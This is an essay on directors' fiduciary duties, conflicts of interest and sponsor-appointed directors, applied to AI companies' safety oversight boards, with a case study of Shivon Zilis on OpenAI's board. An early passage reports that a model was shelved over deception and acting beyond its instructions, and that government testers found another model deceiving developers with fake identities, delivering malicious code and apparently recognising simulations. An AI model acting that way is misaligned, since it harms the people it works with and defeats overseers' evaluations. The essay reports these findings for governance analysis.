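# Directors' Private Obligations and Board Oversight of AI Safety Decisions

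## What boards owe and how a director can be privately bound

A private obligation is a promise, payment, personal tie or outside duty that gives a director a reason to act other than the organisation's interest. Directors form the board, the small group that holds final authority over a company or charity, and the law expects them to use that authority for the organisation. Nearly all of them have other commitments, because boards recruit people who run companies, invest, or know the industry. Some of these commitments are harmless, but others decide a director's vote before the meeting starts, and courts, legislators and the people who draft governance codes have long worked to tell them apart. Their answers now matter to boards that decide whether to train, release, restrict or halt an AI system because of the harm it might do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude,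 have both built unusual boards partly to make such decisions.

### A release with ambiguous test results

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer event and that some users promised to move to Anthropic's models.

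The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, was harder to interpret. Jackson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model used fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to their projects. It made such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so it may have thought the victims were imaginary. Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure and also attacked targets it had stated were real. Another careful reader could give the same results less weight.

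Suppose results like these reach a company before a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 policy that the company has said it will update, staff write two documents. A Capabilities Report describes what the model can do. A Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation earlier in development, before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues.

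Directors come late in this process. A staff panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the panel. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board can review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it. So under the framework an approved release goes ahead unless directors step in.

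The SSC's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and two state attorneys general set terms for not objecting. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC has an effective approval right over the business's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony by the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data delayed a model on many other occasions.

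These directors do not run the tests themselves, so they depend on what staff tell them and on one another's candour. A private obligation can damage both.

### Whom directors serve

Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. In an ordinary company the board serves the stockholders. The state's business court, the Delaware Court of Chancery, said in *In re Trados* (2013, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*) that directors must try to maximise the corporation's long-term value for the people who own what is left after contractual claims are met. Directors need not follow stockholders' current wishes, and they should not favour an investor's special contract rights over the common stock.

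A nonprofit has no stockholders, so OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe their duties to the organisation, to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to the public as beneficiary. Humanity cannot easily sue, so Delaware's attorney general represents it, as the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains.

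The public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, falls between the two. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), a PBC's board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The form dates from 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or planning to be, but judges have said little about what their directors owe. The first written decision on the sale of a PBC, *Drakes Landing*, came only in July 2026. Richards Layton's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports that the court applied a statutory safe harbour and held that PBC directors selling control need not simply seek the best price for stockholders. According to Morrison Foerster (2026),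 the safe harbour requires that the director's balancing decision be informed and disinterested, and not be one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. PBC directors therefore have very wide latitude, and an undisclosed personal stake is one of the few things that could remove it.

OpenAI combines these arrangements in an unusual way. Its nonprofit controls the PBC that runs the business. The PBC's directors balance interests as other PBC directors do, except on safety and security, where the charter allows them to consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it draws that line. The complaint seems fair, because if management presents a release as a product launch, the directors weigh stockholders' interests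 again.

### Loyalty, care and the courts

Whomever they serve, directors owe two fiduciary duties, care and loyalty, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions. They must consider all the material information reasonably available to them, and courts find a breach only where they were grossly negligent (McLaughlin 2006, *Good Faith*). Most companies also use their charters to spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but directors have no comparable protection for disloyalty.

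The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the corporation's interest ahead of any interest of their own that stockholders in general do not share. Judges consider whether a director is disinterested and independent. A disinterested director does not stand on both sides of a transaction and expects no personal gain from it beyond what all stockholders get. An independent director decides on the merits, without ties that would make the decision depend on someone else's wishes. McLaughlin quotes a Delaware judge's remark that a fiduciary can be disloyal for many reasons besides personal profit.

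When someone sues over a board's decision, the court normally starts from the business judgment rule. Under this rule, the court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it upholds the decision if any rational case for it exists. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that disinterested and independent directors were not a majority of those deciding, which the court determines by examining each director individually. If the plaintiff succeeds, the court applies the strictest standard, entire fairness, and the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. Their honest belief that the deal was fair is not a defence. The *Trados* board lacked a disinterested and independent majority and had to meet this test.

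These standards developed around mergers, pay and sales of companies, and they fit safety decisions awkwardly. A release has no price for a judge to examine. The definition of a disinterested director is also a problem, because it compares directors with stockholders. A director who owns shares normally counts as disinterested if they gain from a release only as every other stockholder does. But OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' gain when they decide a safety question. A shareholding that would raise no concern in a merger case could therefore be a serious private obligation in a safety decision.

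### Five kinds of private obligation

An obligation is private if it comes from outside the boardroom, even if everyone on the board knows about it. A strong opinion is not an obligation. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Unlike a commitment to somebody outside, such views are open to argument from colleagues, and the director can change them.

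The simplest case is a promise about a vote, as when an investor backs a candidate for the board and the candidate agrees in return to support whatever releases management proposes. A director who had promised a campaign group to oppose every release would be just as bound, even if the cause were good.

Third parties that pay a director usually give no instructions. A chip supplier might pay a director a yearly consulting fee and never mention the model, although both know the supplier will sell more chips if the model ships.

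A director who has promised secrecy can still vote freely but is restricted in what they may say. A director who advises a rival laboratory under a confidentiality agreement may know that a training method went wrong there but be unable to tell the board before it approves the same method. The leading example in AI is Shivon Zilis's promise of secrecy while on OpenAI's board.

Personal ties include family, romance and friendship. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, recruited his close friend Michael Ovitz as president, and stockholders alleged that the board left the negotiation to Eisner. Ovitz left after 14 months with about $140 million. According to McLaughlin, the court found in 2005, after a trial, that the directors fell well short of best practice but did not breach their duties.

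The last kind is a duty to another organisation. A dual fiduciary owes fiduciary duties to two organisations whose interests may conflict. Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit are dual fiduciaries because they also sit on the PBC's board. An outside employer can create the same problem. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors appointed since the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. It says this may create conflicts of interest but does not accuse either director of wrongdoing.

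### Existence, materiality and knowledge

Arguments about conflicts of interest often go wrong because people confuse the questions of whether a private obligation exists, whether it matters to the decision, and whether the board knows of it.

A contract or bank statement will show whether a director receives a consulting fee from a chip supplier, but whether the fee matters depends on the director and the decision. In law, the fee is "material" if it is important enough to affect the judgment of the director or of those who should have been told about it. A $50,000 fee might be negligible to a billionaire but a third of a retired academic's income. It is relevant to releasing a model that will need a great many chips, but hardly relevant to choosing an auditor.

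Critics tend to mistake a tie for proof of bias, while companies mistake disclosure for proof that a tie is harmless. Disclosure to the board is important mostly because, without it, the director who receives a fee is the only one deciding whether it matters. Even a board that knows about a tie may judge its own members leniently. California's agreement with OpenAI requires that most of the PBC's directors be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say which directors count as independent and by what standard.

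Disclosure makes some obligations safe because it lets the board allow for them. Suppose a director's sister runs the safety team at a competitor. If the board knows, it can keep papers about that competitor away from the director and seek another view of the competitor's plans. If it doesn't know, it may base its own release date on the director's confident guess about those plans without asking where the confidence comes from. Even a promise of secrecy can become manageable this way, because a director can often reveal that the promise exists without revealing what it covers.

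Disclosure does not solve the problem with other obligations. If a director announces a promise to vote for the release, the board benefits from knowing that no test result will change that vote. But the director has still given up the independent judgment that the *Trados* court expected directors to exercise.

Disclosure can also fail to resolve a conflict that most of a board shares. The usual remedy is recusal, a director's withdrawal from a decision, including its discussion, papers and vote, but if most directors recuse themselves, too few remain to decide. OpenAI's overlapping boards have this problem, and the attorneys general responded by trying to reduce the conflict. The nonprofit and the PBC have the same mission, and the PBC's directors must consider only that mission on safety, so a dual director should in principle have the same duty on both boards when deciding safety matters.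 The SSC's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, at least one more director must serve only the nonprofit within a year of the restructuring, and dual directors must take annual training on their duties. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain still counted Kolter as the only director without a seat on both boards.

### How a bound director weakens a decision

A privately bound director's vote is often the least important way they can influence a decision, though it is the most obvious. On a committee of five, one compromised vote changes the outcome only when the other four split evenly. Votes are also recorded, and recusal prevents the director from voting.

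A director with a private duty to a rival, customer or investor has a reason to pass on what the board discusses, such as a model's delay, before it is public. The risk is greatest in the seats with the most access. The SSC's chair, for instance, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives all the safety information that the PBC's directors receive. The committee could hardly do its job without this access, but it makes any private obligation of the chair more dangerous than the same obligation in another seat.

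A board can also lack information that one of its directors holds, and recusal does not fix that. If the director who knows of the rival laboratory's failed training method leaves the meeting, the other directors still do not learn of it. Even if they are disinterested and diligent and read every page of the Safeguards Report, they will decide without the most important fact. They have met their duty of care, since that fact was not reasonably available to them.

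Influence on colleagues and staff is the hardest to see. Directors talk between meetings, suggest which expert to consult, and ask staff whether a result is solid enough to go in the report. Kolter testified that the SSC's questions delayed models much more often than its formal requests did, which gives some idea of how much effect informal influence can have. Those questions were a proper part of the committee's work, but a director with a reason to slow or hurry a release could use the same method, and the minutes would show only a request for more data. Pressure on the staff who write the reports acts earlier in the process and changes what every other director reads.

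## Promises about votes and directors who represent a sponsor

Many directors are chosen by a sponsor, which may be an investor, company or campaign group. Sponsors usually want something in return, and courts in Delaware and Britain have spent decades deciding how much a director can give. Broadly, a sponsor may try to persuade its director but may not dictate how the director votes. The rule has large exceptions, and since 2024 a Delaware company has been able to grant by contract much of what a director cannot promise alone.

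### Why a director cannot sell a vote

The leading Delaware case concerns the American Independent Oil Company, which ten shareholders formed in 1947 to drill for oil in the neutral zone between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The shareholders chose its fifteen directors in proportion to their stock. In 1950 a group with a majority of the stock signed a contract appointing its eight directors as "agents". The group promised to do its best to make those directors vote as any seven agents decided or, if seven could not agree, as an arbitrator decided. The group later said that it had wanted to stop Phillips Petroleum, another shareholder, from gaining control.

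In December 1954 two of the group's directors broke ranks at a board meeting. The others accused them of violating the contract, and shareholders outside the group sued. Seitz (1956), in *Abercrombie v. Davies*, held the contract invalid so far as it controlled directors. The reasoning of Collins Seitz, then Delaware's chancellor, comes down to four premises:

1. Delaware's statute gives the management of a company to its board. Shareholders elect the board but do not make its decisions.
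2. A director's vote is therefore not the director's property. The director holds it for the company.
3. Holding it for the company means using one's own best judgment when the question comes up.
4. A binding promise settles the vote beforehand or hands it to someone else, so the director may have to vote against that judgment.

If these arguments are right, a court should refuse to enforce the promise even if the directors have behaved well. The group objected that directors vote as their shareholders wish anyway. Seitz thought this was no reason for a court to enforce the practice, and he allowed shareholders to agree only on "a course of persuasion". He also noted that seven agents were a minority of a fifteen-member board, so the contract could let a minority, or an arbitrator with no stake in the company, decide for the whole board.

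English law also lets shareholders vote in their own interest. Walton (1974), in *Northern Counties Securities, Ltd v Jackson & Steeple, Ltd*, explained that a director voting in the boardroom has a fiduciary duty, but the same person voting their own shares is using their property and may vote as they please.

The *Abercrombie* ruling left the group with plenty of influence. Seitz at first let the shareholders go on pooling their own votes, remarking that the power to elect directors does a lot to shape their opinions. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down that part too in 1957, because the contract amounted to a voting trust but did not follow the required formalities. Any majority can still replace a disobedient director at the next election, though. A director who expects to lose the seat for halting a model therefore has a reason to let the release go ahead, even without having promised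 anyone to do so.

### Promises made early and promises nobody wrote down

Suppose a candidate promises an investor, before the election, to support every release that management proposes. The candidate owes the company nothing yet, but the promise has no effect until they become a director and vote, and by then they owe the company a duty. The oil contract had the same feature, since it also covered whoever might represent the shareholders later. The new director may break the promise, and must do so if they judge that a release should not go ahead.

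Seitz worried that a director might feel obliged to honour a decision they thought wrong, whether or not a court would enforce the promise, because decent people keep their word. The safest course is to tell both the sponsor and the board that the promise no longer stands. A candidate who only says how they expect to vote is in a different position, provided they can change their mind without owing anyone anything.

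Unwritten expectations about a director's vote protect investors no better. Footprint, which makes biodegradable food packaging, raised about $90 million in 2019 and early 2020 from some eighty friends-and-family investors. Their contract let them choose one director and barred the company from weakening their stock without that director's vote. They chose Brian Krzanich, a former chief executive of Intel. The company then amended the contract five times without telling them, and in 2023 it approved a financing that, they said, eliminated their protections. They also said Krzanich had voted with the rest of the board.

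In *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc.* (2026), investors argued that their contract implicitly required a director to protect them and that any other reading was absurd. J. Travis Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the claim. He found no gap in the contract to fill, because Delaware law already settles what a director owes and to whom. A director with a contractual duty to one class of stock and a fiduciary duty to the whole company would have divided loyalties, and Laster doubted that the parties would have agreed to that. The investors did better when they relied on the fiduciary duty to the whole company. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the court applied the entire fairness standard in a later ruling on the same financing because five of the ten directors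 had conflicts.

The same reasoning applies to sponsors with better motives. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board. *Guilbeau* probably applies to public benefit corporations too, and if so, the directors they elect have no duty to obey them. The trustees could not enforce even a director's explicit promise to halt a dangerous model, so they would have to rely on choosing the right person.

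### Promises the company makes

The objection to promised votes does not apply to a company's ten-year lease, although the lease also limits what later directors can decide. This is because the board knowingly made the promise for the company, in exchange for something the company wanted.

Directors who regret such a contract cannot escape it by citing their duties. Laster points to *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors had signed a merger agreement without keeping the right to pursue a better offer. The Delaware Supreme Court held them to it. A board can still break the contract, but the company then faces damages or a court order.

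The litigation over the investment bank Moelis & Company concerned how much of its own authority a board may sign away. When the company went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, received a right to approve a range of corporate actions in advance. The board also had to recommend his choices for a majority of its seats, according to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*. He already had 96.8% of the voting power, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). That was enough to elect the directors, but the contract also let him block those actions between elections.

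A pension fund sued in 2023, and in February 2024 Laster held such terms invalid. He relied on the test Seitz had used, of whether a contract takes away "in a very substantial way" the directors' freedom to decide. Many other companies had similar contracts, and their lawyers were alarmed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It* describes how quickly the legislature responded with section 122(18) of the corporation statute, which took effect that August.

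Under section 122(18), a company may agree with a stockholder to restrict its own actions or to seek someone's approval before acting. It may also promise that its present or future directors will or won't take particular actions (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2024). This sounds much like the oil contract, except that the company makes the promise. According to the bill's official synopsis, directors keep their fiduciary duties. So a director may still vote against what the company promised, and the company then pays for the breach.

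An older Delaware rule handles the problem more neatly for close corporations, which have few shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), holders of a majority of the stock may also restrict the directors' discretion, but responsibility then moves from the directors to the stockholders who signed the agreement. Section 122(18) does not shift responsibility this way, so a sponsor can gain a veto without automatically taking on a director's duties.

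In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision, but only because the fund had waited almost nine years to sue. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* explains that the court considered the terms voidable at most, which meant a challenger could lose the right to contest them by waiting too long. The court did not decide whether the terms were lawful. It also did not apply the new statute, which does not affect suits already pending when it took effect, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

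Seitz's test therefore probably still governs contracts outside section 122(18), such as a pledge about board votes to a campaign group that owns no stock. Under that section, an AI company's investors could ask for substantial rights, such as a right to approve any delay of a flagship model beyond ninety days. The Delaware Code makes such a clause unenforceable against the company if it contradicts the company's charter. OpenAI's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, therefore also provides a strong argument against any investor veto over a safety delay. No court has ruled on the point.

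Britain reached a similar compromise earlier. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, but a director does not breach this duty by following an agreement, duly made by the company, that restricts its directors' future discretion, or by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises.

The exception follows *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1992. In return for a large payment, the club and its directors had promised their landlord to support its plans for redeveloping the ground and not to back the local council's rival scheme. The directors later wanted to give a planning inquiry a different opinion, and argued that no contract could stop them from saying what they now thought best for the club. The court rejected this argument, holding that directors who honestly believe a contract benefits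 the company when they sign it may commit themselves to whatever is needed to carry it out. On this view, they exercise their judgment when they sign, and Seitz's third premise needs amending to allow for that. The exception does not cover a director's private side promise, because the company never agreed to it.

### Directors who already work for the sponsor

Most sponsors don't need a promise from their director, because the director already works for them. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Signal Companies owned just over half of UOP and wanted the rest. Two UOP directors, who were also Signal officers, used UOP's information to write a study for Signal showing that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal offered $21, and UOP's outside directors never saw the study. Paying $24 would have lowered Signal's expected return by about 0.2 percentage points and given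 the other shareholders over $17 million more. The Delaware Supreme Court held that there is "no dilution" of a director's duty when the director serves two companies, so the director owes the full duty to each.

*Trados* applied the principle to venture capital. Investors in Trados, a translation software company, held preferred stock, which entitled them to be paid before the common stockholders. Their representatives on the board favoured a sale, and the company was sold in 2005 for $60 million. The preferred holders received about $52 million, managers took most of the rest under a bonus plan, and the common stockholders got nothing. Laster found after trial that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent, and that they had never seriously considered the common stockholders. The directors still won, because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale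 either.

The House of Lords considered inaction by a sponsor's directors in *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1958). The society had set up a textile company with two experienced outsiders and appointed three of its five directors. Once it no longer needed the outsiders, it withheld supplies from the company and moved the trade to its own department, while its three directors did nothing to resist. Lord Denning thought that their position became impossible as soon as the society's interests conflicted with the company's, and that they had wrongly put the society first. The Lords ordered the society to buy the outsiders' shares at a fair price.

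A recent Delaware case closely resembles this, although so far it rests on allegations. Porsche put $2.9 million into Zync, a start-up making in-car entertainment software, and appointed an employee, Christian Knörle, to its three-member board. Zync could not issue new securities without his approval. Zync says Knörle refused to act on two rescue financings without instructions from his superior, and both fell through. Meanwhile, Mercedes had signed a contract that Zync expected to bring in $40 million by 2028. Zync ran out of money and shut down.

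In *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A.*, Laster (2026) refused to dismiss the company's claims. Porsche had argued that no investor would wreck its own investment. Laster replied that losing a small stake might be worth it to keep a technology away from Mercedes and BMW. He also held that directors can breach their duty by deliberately failing to act, even without a formal vote.

Inaction matters especially at OpenAI because an approved release goes ahead unless directors step in. A director could serve a sponsor that stands to gain from the release just by slowing the committee's review.

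Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) warns that a stockholder who tells its director to harm the company may itself be liable for aiding the breach, even where the charter protects the director from damages, and that a contract excusing the stockholder may be void. It adds that sponsors are usually better off holding a veto themselves than giving it to their director. This helps keep the sponsor's interests out of the director's vote, though the company may be no better off. One trial judge, Laster, has shaped much of the modern doctrine by writing *Trados*, the *Moelis* trial decision, *Guilbeau* and *Zync*, but the older Supreme Court cases reach similar conclusions.

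### Pay from the sponsor

A sponsor can also pay a director who has never worked for it. In 2013 the hedge fund Elliott Management proposed five directors for the oil company Hess. Elliott offered each of them $30,000 for every percentage point by which Hess's return beat that of its peers over three years, up to $9 million. At the fertiliser company Agrium, the fund Jana Partners offered its candidates a share of its profit on Agrium stock. Critics called such arrangements a "golden leash". Agrium's shareholders rejected all of Jana's candidates. Elliott's candidates gave up the bonuses shortly before Hess settled and took three of them onto its board.

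Neither fund asked for a promise about votes, and both could say that the candidates would earn money only if shareholders did. The objection is that the bonus follows a timetable the rest of the board does not share. If an AI company's sponsored directors had the Hess terms, and delaying a model for safety reasons would lower the company's return by twenty percentage points relative to its peers, each of them would lose $600,000 by voting for the delay. The delay might prevent harm to people who own no shares, or harm that would occur after the three years ended.

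The law firm Wachtell Lipton responded in 2013 with a model bylaw that disqualified directors who took such pay. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, opposed companies that adopted it without asking their shareholders. Disclosure proved easier to agree on, and since 2016 Nasdaq's rule 5250(b)(3) has required listed companies to publish, at least once a year, the material terms of any third-party payment to a director or candidate in connection with that role.

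The rule leaves out a lot:

- It does not cover arrangements that only reimburse a candidate's expenses.
- It exempts an arrangement that existed before the candidacy if the company has publicly disclosed the relationship. A fund partner whose ordinary pay depends on the investment can fall under this exemption, and so could an employee such as Knörle.
- Payment for something other than board service, such as a chip supplier's consulting fee, may fall outside it.
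- A promise with no money attached is not pay at all.
- The company relies on its directors to answer its questions truthfully.

The rule also applies only to companies listed on Nasdaq. The New York Stock Exchange, where Hess and Agrium traded, has no equivalent rule, and a private AI laboratory has no such duty.

British law goes further in section 176 of the Companies Act, which bars directors from accepting benefits from third parties for being a director, unless nobody could reasonably expect a conflict to result. But the section exempts benefits from whoever supplies the director's services to the company, so a sponsor may be able to keep paying an employee it lends to the company as a director.

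### The case for sponsors' directors

The US law firm Honigman sees little point in letting a class of shareholders elect a director who will not argue for that class's views. In its view, a problem arises only when the director goes beyond advocacy and acts for the sponsor's benefit, such as by using a veto or leaking information. Courts are sometimes warier, and write as if a sponsor's director were a problem to contain.

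Sponsors' directors often know the business well, and the sponsor has money at stake and staff to check management's figures. Josh Lerner's 1995 study found that venture capitalists took more seats on private companies' boards around a change of chief executive, while the number of other outside directors stayed the same. This fits with investors stepping in when a company most needs supervision, although companies in trouble may also have had to give up seats to raise money.

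At the Demoulas family's supermarket business, the chief executive had used an employee walkout and a customer boycott to keep control, and his sisters appointed three outside directors to a board of five. When the directors thought he was preparing to use the same tactics again, they removed him. He challenged the removal in court, claiming they were his sisters' agents. According to Mayer Brown, the court found in April 2026 that the directors had consulted the sisters and taken their concerns into account, which is allowed, and had acted in good faith for the company. Directors without a powerful backer might well have given in to him.

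An AI company's board could also need directors who can stand up to management. Staff who prepare safety reports work for the chief executive, and a director who can consult a sponsor's engineers can question those reports better than one who relies on the board papers. But the director has to discuss the papers with the sponsor to get this help, and those discussions are also the easiest way for a sponsor to misuse its board seat.

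### What a sponsor's director may tell the sponsor

Delaware law is fairly generous in letting sponsors see board information. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that a stockholder is generally presumed to be entitled to the same information as a director if it has a right to the board seat and everyone understands the director to be its representative. In *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange* (2023), a dispute over confidential legal advice, the court listed three limits on this access: an agreement made in advance, an openly formed committee that excludes the director, and a conflict so plain that the director can no longer expect to share the company's lawyers. English law is stricter, since board information belongs to the company and an appointed director generally needs the company's consent to pass it on.

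Directors may not share information in a way that harms the company. Zync alleges that Knörle pressed its founder for drafts of the Mercedes contract and for competitors' internal data, that he suggested a loan would follow, and that the loan never came. Laster thought it reasonable to infer that Porsche wanted the material for its own purposes.

AI laboratories have sponsors of this sort too, because the companies that invest in them may also supply their computers, buy their models or build competing ones. News that a release will slip by three months is valuable to such an investor. A Safeguards Report reveals far more, including which protections are weak. A security plan may describe where the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and who can access them. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

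Corporate law gives these documents limited protection because the main test is whether disclosure harms the company. A leaked method for defeating a safeguard would mostly harm people outside it. A director could tell a trusted investor about the method and honestly believe that the company had lost nothing. OpenAI's directors would find that disclosure harder to defend under their charter.

To protect its money, an investor usually needs to know only that the board has delayed a model, roughly for how long, and what the delay will cost. A board can write that limit into the investment contract before the director takes the seat, while the investor still wants something from the company. If they wait until after a bad test result, each side will suspect the other's reasons for asking.

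Contracts of this kind restrict only what directors disclose outside the board. In *Weinberger*, the harm came from what two directors withheld from the rest of UOP's board, which did not know what price Signal could afford. Similarly, a cloud provider's employee who sits on a laboratory's board might know of a flaw in the servers that store the model's weights, but have an employment contract that forbids telling the other directors.

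## A promise of secrecy: Shivon Zilis on the OpenAI board

Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2020 to 2023. During those years she also worked for Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor. For part of that time she kept a promise not to reveal that Musk was the father of her children. The other directors knew about her job with Musk but not about the promise. These events are unusually well documented because Musk sued OpenAI, and Zilis testified at the trial in Oakland, California, on 6 May 2026.

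### From adviser to director

Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016, the year after it started. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news service, Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, had offered to make her chief operating officer. She thought an organisation with no products did not need one, and offered ten hours a week of unpaid advice instead. She met Musk through OpenAI and went to work at three of his companies, SpaceX, Neuralink and Tesla. *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, by Gold, reports that Musk called her a senior adviser and "chief of staff" in his testimony.

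In August and September 2017 the founders argued over how to pay for the computing power they needed, discussing options including a for-profit company and a merger with Tesla. Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others, and told Musk and another of his employees what she heard from them. The other founders knew this and relied on it. According to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Zilis explained that they wanted awkward subjects to reach Musk when he had time to think, and that she had enough access to him to pick the moment.

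The founders never agreed on a plan, and Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or start pulling away. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and asked how to do right by him. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and added that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

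Zilis told the jury that she had been trying to find out whether Musk still wanted a relationship with OpenAI, since he was still donating and both sides meant to stay on good terms. That is plausible, because Musk kept paying the rent for OpenAI's offices until 2020. But her message asked what would be right for Musk and did not mention OpenAI's interests. She was not yet a director when she wrote it, so she did not owe OpenAI a director's duties.

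Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later invited Zilis to join the board, and she joined in 2020. She testified that she accepted because few people were trying to develop artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit.

### The promise and the July 2022 disclosure

Zilis had twins in 2021. She and Musk had agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she had signed an agreement to that effect. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Mole' or Mother of Four* reports her testimony that she did not tell Altman because of this agreement. She also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to OpenAI, since public knowledge of the connection would expose the children to security risks. She probably made the promise after joining the board, because Gold dates the start of the arrangement it covered to late 2020.

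In July 2022, Business Insider told Zilis that it was about to report who the father was. She testified that she then told Altman and Brockman, but Brockman recalled learning of Musk's paternity from the press. By either account, the board found out at about the same time as the public.

The directors then considered whether Zilis could stay on the board. Brockman testified that she had described her relationship with Musk as platonic, that other directors wanted to remove her, and that he and Altman voted to keep her. He said "we trusted her" to keep the conflict over Musk under control. He did not describe any formal limit on what she could read or vote on.

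In 2023 Zilis voted for an agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and gained wider rights to its intellectual property. Around the same time, Altman discovered that Musk was planning a rival company and recruiting OpenAI's staff. In a text that a court report on the site Sarkariforms dates to February 2023, Zilis told a friend that she had to resign from the board because Musk's "effort has become well known". In another message she wrote that when the father of her children was starting a competitor and would recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". She was "bummed" to be leaving, according to *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026).

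Her view of OpenAI changed after she left. She testified that she was influenced by Musk's criticism of the Microsoft investment and by the part Microsoft's chief executive played in restoring Altman after the board dismissed him in November 2023. She and xAI, Musk's AI company, joined Musk's lawsuit as plaintiffs in the amended complaint of 14 November 2024 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In April 2025 California's attorney general refused to give Musk and Zilis relator status, which would have let them sue in the attorney general's name (OpenAI, *Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025). Zilis dropped her claims before the trial.

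### What the board knew

People who discuss the case often run several facts together, and the board's knowledge of each was different.

| Fact | What the board knew |
|---|---|
| Zilis worked for Musk's companies | Altman and Brockman knew when she joined |
| She carried messages between Musk and the founders | Altman and Brockman knew, because they had used her for this |
| She asked Musk in 2018 whether to "keep info flowing" | Probably nothing, since the texts were private |
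| Musk was the father of her children | Nothing until July 2022 |
| Musk planned a rival company | Altman had found out by February 2023; when Zilis knew is in dispute |

The word "conduit", used repeatedly at the trial, blurs the distinction between the second and third rows. It can mean a go-between whom both sides know about, which is useful when founders are "kind of bad at speaking to each other", as Zilis said OpenAI's were. It can also mean someone who stays friendly with an organisation in order to pass information to a person who has left it. The 2018 texts are evidence that Zilis considered the latter role before she was a director, but they are weaker evidence of what she did after 2020.

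### Did the secret impair the board's oversight?

The argument that it did needs no claim that Zilis leaked anything or voted as Musk wished:

1. Musk had interests of his own in what OpenAI's board decided. He had helped to found it, had tried to hire its researchers, and ran companies that worked on AI.
2. A director who has children with such a person has a strong and lasting reason to consider his interests.
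3. A board needs to know of a tie that strong in order to decide what the director should read, discuss and vote on.
4. Because of the promise, OpenAI's board did not know of this tie from 2021 until July 2022.
5. During that time the only director who could judge whether the tie mattered was therefore Zilis herself.

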